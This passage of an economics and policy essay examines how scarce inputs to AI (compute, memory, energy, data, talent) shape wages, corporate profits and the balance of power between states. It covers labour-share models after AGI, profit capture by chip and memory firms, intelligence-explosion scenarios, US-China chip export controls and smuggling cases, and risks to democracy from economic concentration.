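In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. They call the benefit "much less assured" because Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. The example above supports their point, since workers earn more after AGI than they did without any compute, but less than when AI could only plan. A worker in 2026 may be much closer to the planning-only row than to the no-compute row. Thompson and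 colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

They also question whether compute will keep growing. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have recently improved much faster, by about 49 per cent a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI. But if chips stopped improving and spending grew 5 per cent a year with the economy, compute would take more than 180 years to reach even the lower total for human work. Some tasks may also stay cheaper for people to do. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

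A single bottleneck task that AI can never do would change the result far more. If robots never learn to build, the example stays in its second row and workers receive everything. The long-run labour share is therefore close to zero if AI can do every bottleneck task and close to 100 per cent if it can do all but one. Nobody can tell from today's labour share which outcome to expect, because the share might rise for years even if AI eventually removes the last bottleneck.

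Some work may keep its value because people want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero, although engines replaced them for most uses. If newly rich people spent a fixed fraction of their income on human care and performance, the labour share would not fall below that fraction. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. That is plausible for medical diagnosis but much less so for a football match.

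Competition for natural resources is a more serious threat to wages. Workers in Restrepo's AGI-free zone would have to outbid data centres for land. Restrepo accepts that in that case his proof covers only the sum of wages and income from land, so people who own no land could lose.

Trammell and Korinek work out how better robots could lower wages. In their model, robots are perfect substitutes for people, land is fixed, and all technical progress goes into robots. Investors keep adding robots until a dollar spent on them earns only the normal return. If a dollar then buys twice as much robot work, that work has to sell for half as much, and so does the human work that competes with it. Repeated improvements push wages towards zero. Without a fixed resource, the return on investment would rise instead and wages would not fall.

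The result depends heavily on perfect substitution. If people and robots differ even slightly, the growing number of robots makes human work more valuable. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages rise as long as $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is less than the share of income that does not go to natural resources, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between people and robots. Resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today. At exactly 5 per cent, wages would rise for any $\sigma$ below 20, which is a very high value. If resources became so scarce that they took 50 per cent, wages would rise only if $\sigma$ were below 2.

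Wages can fall even without a land shortage if investors buy robots instead of tools for workers. This cannot happen in Restrepo's model because workers there need no equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's version, they do. If the owners of equipment receive a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, human work has to improve at least half as fast as robots do to keep wages from falling.

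### Who has earned the profits so far

The AI supply chain is an early test of whether the scarcest input earns the most. According to *AI Value Capture*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), infrastructure companies captured all the value from 2023 to 2025, and model developers began to take much of it in 2026.

| Company and measure | Earlier | Later |
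|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, operating margin | 63% (autumn 2025) | 67% (autumn 2026) |
| SK Hynix, operating margin | 47% (autumn 2025) | 80% (autumn 2026) |
| Anthropic, gross margin on running its models | 38% (end of 2025) | over 70% (May 2026) |

Memory fits the theory best. SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Although it supplies only one component, it earned about four-fifths as much as Nvidia, the leading chip designer, which made $77.5 billion in a quarter that ended in October. SK Hynix's revenue was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, but its costs were only 1.6 times as high. At the previous year's margin on those costs, its revenue would have been about $49 billion lower. That difference is a rough measure of one quarter's additional scarcity rent, although some of it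 came from memory for phones and ordinary servers.

SK Hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to Dong's *Demand is twice supply* (2026), a Chinese report on the investor call. Its capacity was effectively sold out to 2029. Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026) reports that the company expects the shortage to last until 2030.

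Investors seem less sure that the profits will last. In August 2026, according to S&P Global, shares in Micron, another memory maker, cost only six times the earnings that analysts expected for fiscal 2027. Investors who expected such profits to continue for decades would pay far more. Memory has a long history of booms and busts, but in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, Hsiao (2026) sees signs that this pattern is changing. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The deposits and agreed price range in these agreements protect the company from a slump, but probably also limit what it can charge in a shortage.

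Scarcity alone does not explain Nvidia's profits. If memory were the only bottleneck, memory makers could raise prices until Nvidia earned no more than a normal return. But Nvidia kept a gross margin of about 75 per cent, so its chip designs and software must also be hard to replace, or it must bargain well with its suppliers. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). More expensive memory is a likely reason, because the new Rubin systems contain much more of it.

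TSMC fits the theory worst because it controls a bottleneck but has left much of the rent to its customers. It cannot meet demand, yet by May 2026 it had not raised its prices much, which Nishball and colleagues call a strategic error. TSMC may prefer to keep its customers loyal for the years after the shortage.

Some of that rent went to the companies that lease out chips. By May the price of a one-year H100 lease had risen 40 per cent from its low in October 2025, although the chip was several years old. But the largest cloud companies spend about as much on new equipment as their businesses bring in, so higher lease prices have not yet left them with much spare cash.

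Model developers gained because newer chips and better software made answers far cheaper to produce, and because no developer had enough compute to serve the whole market, which weakened price competition. Nishball and colleagues expect these gross margins to last. But gross margins exclude the cost of research and training, so a developer with a 70 per cent gross margin can still lose money. In 2025, Anthropic spent more of its compute budget on research and training than on serving users.

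Users also gained. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025. By May, SemiAnalysis was spending about 30 per cent as much on AI as on its staff, and it believed the AI's work was worth far more than it cost. But SemiAnalysis sells research on AI, so it is not a typical customer, and most executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity.

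Nvidia and SK Hynix together earned operating profits at a yearly rate of about $560 billion. That equals roughly 1.8 per cent of American GDP, although both companies sell worldwide. Computing's share of income may therefore be rising again after its long decline, because firms are finding new uses for chips faster than factories can make them.

### Policies for different kinds of scarcity

Retraining makes most sense if human work remains the bottleneck, because it moves people into the jobs that pay best, but AI may take over those jobs too. Suppose a two-year course costs a worker two years' pay. If AI has a one-in-five chance each year of taking over the new job, the job lasts five years on average after the course. It then has to pay 40 per cent more than the old one for the worker to break even. If the job lasts 30 years, a raise of 7 per cent is enough. When algorithms set the pace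 of automation and wages fluctuate sharply, insurance against sudden losses may help more than training. Restrepo considers sharing these risks a central question for policy.

Governments could also try to steer research towards tools that make workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this can work permanently, because the higher wages rise, the more money firms can save by replacing people.

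Taxing compute makes sense if chips are scarce and their owners collect the rent. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A 10 per cent tax on Nvidia's sales, at their current rate, would raise about $46 billion a year. That could pay for a great deal of research, but it is roughly $135 for each American, which is too little to replace anyone's wages.

The main objection to a tax is that high profits pay for the factories that will end the shortage. SK Hynix plans to invest much more in 2027, and a tax could make it build less. But the companies are not spending all their profits on new capacity. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter, and SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won, or $75 billion, for 2026. A tax on profits that exempted new factories would probably do less harm than a tax on every chip. After AGI, taxing compute would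 do more harm than it does now, since economic growth in Restrepo's model comes from compute.

If land or minerals become the bottleneck, governments can tax them without reducing the supply of land. Natural resources earn 5 per cent of total income. If output grew tenfold and that share stayed the same, this income would equal half of today's GDP, so taxing it could do more to replace wages than the 5 per cent share suggests. Current landowners would resist the tax because they paid for their land expecting to keep the income.

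Spreading ownership would suit the final outcome Restrepo describes, in which nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. He suggests either a tax-funded universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. A public fund would have to buy a wide range of assets, because the largest gains moved from chips to memory and model developers within three years. It would also have to keep buying, since frontier chips become outdated in about four years.

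Timing may be the hardest part. Thompson and colleagues worry that AI's owners could gain so much political power that workers no longer receive what their work is worth. Restrepo argues that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI they would not be missed. Workers whose strikes no longer threatened the economy would find it harder to win or keep a universal income. Buying the public a stake before AGI would reduce that danger, but taxpayers would bear the loss if AGI came much later than investors expect.

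## Which firms and states gain from each bottleneck

The owner of a scarce input can refuse to sell it, so a bottleneck brings power as well as profit. Well before AGI seemed close, analysts began to argue about which input would matter most. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), grouped data, algorithms and computing power as "the AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*.

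Scarce data favours populous states with weak privacy laws, scarce algorithms favour countries that attract the best researchers, and scarce compute favours whoever controls the chips. An article in Foreign Affairs argued that China did well in data and algorithms, and that policymakers were neglecting compute, which one country can use to put pressure on another.

When CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, they named talent more often than compute as the limit on their projects, and a lack of data was a more common reason to reject a project than a lack of compute. *Resource Democratization*, a later paper on the survey, reports the same pattern among more than 500 respondents. However, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, over three-quarters of researchers cited a lack of compute as a reason for revising projects. About 59 per cent called compute the main driver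 of the past decade's progress, but only 40 per cent expected it to drive the next decade's.

The survey is a poor guide to who will build AGI first. Its lead author, Micah Musser, argued that policy should serve the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible advice for a science ministry, but the companies trying to build AGI are the ones training those models, and CSET found that the heaviest users of compute worried about it most.

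### Three ways for progress to accelerate

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, links the distribution of power to how much of the supply chain AI has to improve before progress accelerates. AI might need to improve only its own software, or it might also have to design better chips. If that is still not enough, robots might have to build and run more chip factories.

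Forethought estimates about a 50 per cent chance that progress would accelerate from software alone, rising to 75 per cent with chip technology added and 90 per cent with chip production as well. These figures assume that AI has already automated the work involved and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. They imply about a 25 per cent chance that acceleration has to wait for chip technology and a 15 per cent chance that it has to wait for chip production.

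| What AI has to improve | Chance that this is needed and enough | Main delay | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | months to train a model | owners of chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Software and chip technology | 25% | many months to produce new chips | also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 15% | years to build factories | also China, the Gulf states and many others |
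| Nothing is enough | 10% | – | – |

These numbers are very rough. The estimate for software depends on a return to research of about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 for the whole feedback loop would make a software-only acceleration less likely. Even on Forethought's own numbers, there is a 40 per cent chance that acceleration would need the cooperation of chipmakers outside the United States or a great deal of new industry.

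### Software progress and copying

Rapid software progress would favour whoever already had the most chips, since rivals would have no time to build more. In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Washington think tank IAPS.

Faster progress also makes the same lead more valuable. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rivals and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Its lead then multiplies its effective compute by 1.7. If AI speeds up progress tenfold, the same six months multiply it by 3⁵, or 243. This is why Forethought thinks power could end up with a single country or even a single company.

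The lead would shrink again if software stopped improving. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. At ten times today's pace, the leader would reach that point in seven or eight months, and a rival six months behind would match its software six months later. The leader would have to use that time to gain a more durable advantage, such as a much larger stock of chips.

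Theft could close the gap sooner. A trained model is a file of numbers, which a thief can steal remotely (Carvalho 2025, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*). But a thief with a fifth of the chips can run only a fifth as many copies. A stolen model would also go out of date quickly. If progress were ten times as fast as today, it would fall behind the newest version by a factor of 1.7 in under three weeks.

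Imitation is slower than theft but often legal. IAPS notes that in late 2024 DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4, a 2023 model, at roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to better algorithms and chips. Imitators can also train on a leading model's answers, but only if the company releases the model. The leading laboratories already have stronger models they have not released, and a company would have even more reason to withhold its best model during a software explosion.

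Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread ability more widely than theft or imitation. Like other forms of copying, they protect other countries well against a gradual concentration of power but poorly against a sudden one, because the same delay leaves a copy further behind when progress is fast. If time horizons double every seven months, a model six months behind the leader can do tasks a little over half as long. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it can do tasks less than a third as long.

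It is also unclear which American firms would gain most. The leading laboratories use well under half of the world's AI compute and rent many of their chips. A cloud company that owns the chips could demand a large share of the gains from a laboratory's better algorithms, or use the chips for its own models.

### American allies in the chip supply chain

If AI has to improve chips as well as software, an American laboratory cannot go ahead without TSMC's processors, memory from SK Hynix or Samsung, and ASML's lithography machines. Forethought expects power to be less concentrated in this case because each country in the supply chain can delay the others.

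But cutting off supply would also hurt the supplier. If Taiwan halted chip exports, it would wreck its largest industry and anger the United States, which it counts on for protection. TSMC has not even used its position to raise prices much. The US also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the US government kept the worldwide scope of this claim when it rewrote its chip rules in November.

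The allies' influence would probably grow over time. Forethought observes that a factory can often start producing a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas an improved lithography machine helps only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. The first gains would therefore come mainly from American designers, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers would become more important once design improvements ran out.

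### Countries that can build quickly

If acceleration requires more factories, mines and power stations, Forethought expects China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia to play a larger part, because they can expand industry quickly and face fewer legal obstacles. It says this may favour authoritarian countries in general. American voters' rejection of data centres in November 2026 is consistent with this argument.

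In a race that lasts years, fast growth can matter more than a large lead. The US has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. If American capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and Chinese capacity fourfold, China would catch up in 3.7 years. That could decide a ten-year race, but it would come too late to matter in a software explosion that lasted one year.

The fourfold rate is only an illustration, and China could not reach it today without far more advanced chips than its factories make. The Gulf states have energy and money but import their chips, and the November rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both cases suggest that a strong industrial base brings power only if a country can also make or buy the chips. For China, that depends on whether it can replace the machines that ASML is not allowed to sell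 it.

### The United States and China: chips

The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022 and has changed its policy several times since. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain exports that the government had previously refused by default. Under the conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter has to certify that American buyers have enough of the chip, that production for China will not take factory capacity from them, and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the US also has to test the chips.

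The Chinese government then imposed its own limits. It wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and by August it was admitting Nvidia's H200 only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had American permission for up to 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips.

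Chinese chipmakers have gained from the chip controls. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that they had 41 per cent of the Chinese market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. Because the market is short of chips, Chinese AI companies can still have less computing power than they would have had without the controls, though critics cite such figures as evidence that the controls backfired.

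Keeping chips abroad also became harder in November. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that a new American rule requires licences for the most advanced chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The administration issued the rule on the day President Trump left to meet President Xi. An earlier summit had led to looser rules on the H200, so Chinese companies have to plan for controls that change with diplomacy. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, and The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that this could favour American cloud companies over other operators in Thailand.

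The rule also covers rented computing power. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for new chips if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, and the same run on 750 would take more than four years.

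### Smuggling

American prosecutors have described several ways to evade the controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers cases against 14 defendants. In one, staff of the server maker Super Micro counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also say a Taiwanese broker used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, while a Super Micro co-founder denies the charges. Taiwanese prosecutors separately allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

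If each of the 2,107 servers held eight chips, a common design, they contained almost 17,000 chips, about as many as Meta used for Llama. That is enough for one serious laboratory, but it is only about a thousandth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about a fifth of what Nvidia legally sold to China in one quarter.

Court cases cover only the smugglers who got caught. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) suggests that the problem is wider. Mills adds that the Commerce Department itself approved a sale to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant. The total remains unknown, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power should therefore have a wide margin of error, extending mostly upwards.

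### Energy, data and talent

China looks stronger in the other inputs. *The Weakest Link*, a comparison by the American policy group ARI, puts China's electricity consumption at about twice that of the US. American data centres used more power than China's in 2024 (184 to 231 terawatt-hours against 140), but China can plan and build power supply centrally. In 2023 it also processed 99 per cent of the world's heavy rare earths, which are used in wind turbines and the magnets in cooling equipment.

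Plentiful power helps China use less efficient chips. For a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, chips that do a quarter as much work per watt would add about $8 billion to an electricity bill of $2.6 billion. That is small compared with the price of the chips. A country with cheap electricity can therefore afford to run inferior chips, but it still has to obtain enough of them.

China may have an advantage in data. ARI counts over a billion internet users in China and 316 million in the US, and about 5 copyright lawsuits over AI training in China and at least 47 in the US. However, American companies collect data from users in nearly every country and have better access to the records of companies in allied states. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training on three times as much text takes nine times as much compute, so extra text is of little use to a country short of chips. Population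 also matters less now that laboratories train on scored tasks. China's advantage may be greater in robotics, because its factories could record a great deal of physical work.

ARI expected China to produce 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025 and the US about 40,000. The US still attracted more of the very best AI researchers up to 2022, the latest year in ARI's data. China offers leading scientists signing bonuses of more than $400,000, while American companies have reportedly offered up to $100 million. Either country could lose an advantage in talent more suddenly than any other advantage, because AI that automates research would let chips do the work of scarce researchers.

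The best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models, were some months behind the leading public American ones in late 2026. This is roughly consistent with the chip figures. If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, a country with a fifth of the compute is about eight months behind. This calculation assumes that each country puts all its compute into one model, and the true gap is larger because of unreleased American models. But it suggests that export controls delay China by months rather than years at the present rate of progress.

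### Europe's plan to catch up

Europe has far less computing capacity than either country. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that the European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than one gigawatt. Later that month EUbusiness reported that the EU's AI envoy wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (*Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*).

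If Europe's share is now about 5 per cent and world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its capacity would have to grow 3.4-fold a year for four years, or about 137-fold in total. The planned centres are far too small for that. Europe has more influence through ASML, whose machines every leading chip factory needs, but the Dutch government would have to be willing to use that influence.

### Why governments regulate chips

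Chips are easier to control than algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, and a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide, whereas an employee can memorize an algorithm and leave the laboratory with it. IAPS compares chips to oil, which the Allies denied to Japan and Germany in the Second World War, and argues that chip production is even more concentrated than oil production was.

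The United States tried to control software in January 2025 with a rule that introduced the first export controls on the parameters, or weights, of advanced closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 changes formally removed the controls on weights. American export policy now restricts chips much more tightly than the models that run on them.

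Hardware controls work best on future purchases. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that legitimate data centre operators could, for now, keep using chips they already had. The November rule is stricter about renting, because operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days.

Better algorithms weaken any limit set in units of compute. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year after 2024, and a company may use only 750 H100s. Training a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B would take it about 1,500 days with 2024 methods, 170 days with 2026 methods and 57 days with 2027 methods. Training time would fall more slowly if much of the progress helped only larger training runs. Either way, a fixed threshold can delay a company from reaching the frontier for much longer than it can delay it from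 developing a particular dangerous ability.

Some critics think a shortage of compute helps the country that suffers it. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued after DeepSeek's success that American controls were teaching Chinese companies to use compute efficiently and that China would later combine this skill with its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and universities would be leading the field. This shows that more compute is useful at any given time, but Villasenor's long-term worry could still be right, because a country might lose now and gain later from having had to build its own chip industry. Whether that gain matters depends on whether AGI arrives before the industry is built.

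Buchanan helped shape the early controls in the Biden White House. In *Ben Buchanan on AI*, an interview from late 2025, he describes them as a way to gain time rather than safety. He expects the US to lose its advantage unless it adds energy supply and enforcement staff.

If compute stopped being scarce, regulators would no longer know which sites to inspect, and they could not cut off anyone's supply. They would have to regulate how people use AI, or protect likely targets such as banks and biology laboratories. A software explosion would also weaken chip controls, because it would run on chips that the leading company already had. Export licences would come too late, so a government would need inspectors inside the company's laboratory.

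### The speed of progress and the speed of institutions

Governments act slowly even when they agree on what to do. The US took 22 months to issue, abandon and formally cancel its January 2025 chip rule. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 70-fold over those 22 months. The alleged deception over Super Micro's servers took place in 2025, but the first defendant's sentencing is due in September 2027. A laboratory that automated its research in early 2027 might have far more capable systems before a court had finished with a case about the previous generation of chips.

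Slower progress gives opponents time to organise. Voters can reject data centres, workers can demand a share of the gains, and rival states can build chip industries. That spreads power, but it doesn't always improve policy. The leading companies also get time to lobby, and an authoritarian state could use the delay to catch up.

Gradual change can also escape attention. Carvalho expects governments to exempt AI companies from one rule after another, on land, energy, data or competition, each time for a reason that seems good. No single exemption would be large enough to provoke much opposition. A sudden breakthrough would be easier to notice, although it would leave less time to respond.

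Jones adds that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some harms forward, because AI has to improve nearly every essential task to make a country much richer but may only need to break one to do great damage. If AI becomes superhuman at hacking, patients at a hospital that depends on ten systems gain little, but an attacker who disables one of those systems can close the hospital. Jones's examples are attacks on the financial system and on a virology laboratory.

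The comparison has limits, because attackers have bottlenecks too. Someone who steals the design of a virus still has to grow and spread it, and defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software first. Even so, AI that is excellent at programming but poor at physical work would favour attackers on computer networks before most people became noticeably richer. It would also give small states and criminal groups power that does not require an industrial base.

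### Concentrated economies and democracy

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and then undermines democracy. In his scenario, AGI needs enormous investment and secret knowledge. The American government wants to stay ahead of China, so it protects a few companies from competition and guards their models. Government backing lets these companies borrow cheaply and buy up suppliers of energy and chips.

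A firm that has dismissed most of its accountants and rebuilt its work around one company's AI cannot easily go back, so the AI company can raise its price until it takes most of the savings. Carvalho argues that the company could also threaten to cut off a whole country's access, which would have the effect of a national strike. America's allies would depend on the United States for cognitive work as well as defence. They would also struggle to tax the AI companies, which could report their profits elsewhere, just as they lost income tax from displaced workers. A universal income would therefore be hardest to finance in countries without AI companies of their own.

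This first part of the argument requires a lasting shortage of compute or knowledge. In late 2026, a country that lost access to American models could switch to open-weight models that were several months behind, if it had enough chips to run them. Carvalho recognises this and considers a world in which AGI is cheap. Profits might then go to companies that sell applications, just as Google and Amazon earned more from the internet than most of the firms that built its equipment. Those companies could still become very powerful but would find it harder to cut off a country.

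The second part does not depend on how many AI companies there are. European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared unrest and needed workers. Once AI and robots can do the work, owners lose much of their economic reason to pay for schools, health care or a universal income. Surveillance could also make protest less effective. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that protests then declined.

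Other things besides material dependence help hold a democracy together. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and has remained democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Many other oil states have not become democracies. Judging by these cases, the state of a country's institutions when AGI arrives may matter more than how much income AGI gives its owners. If so, the speed of the transition is important again.

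Tasks that are slow to automate could also protect democracy for a while. As long as data centres need electricians and hospitals need nurses, those workers can still halt an economy by striking. Office workers would lose that power first. The bottlenecks that hold back growth would thus preserve some political influence for people without capital, though very unevenly.

Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which would do little if the scarce input were something like electricity. The table matches each shortage with a policy that addresses it.

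| Scarce input | Who holds it | Likely distribution of power | Available policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | leading laboratories, mostly American | very concentrated if progress is fast, wider if rivals have time to copy | inspectors inside laboratories, security against theft |
| Chips and memory | American designers and a few manufacturers in allied countries | the US and its allies | export licences, public investment in computing capacity |
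| Power and construction | countries with spare electricity and quick permits, including China and the Gulf states | many countries | faster permits, agreements that exchange energy for chips |
| Data on ordinary jobs | employers, online platforms and populous states | fairly wide unless a few companies buy it all | data-sharing agreements, rules on selling work records |
| Research talent | the US, with China gaining | fairly wide until AI automates research | visas, research training |
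| Work that only people can do | workers with those skills | widest | training, protection of the right to strike |
| Nothing AI needs | anyone with a computer, including attackers | wide, though large application companies may dominate | competition policy, stronger defences for banks and laboratories |
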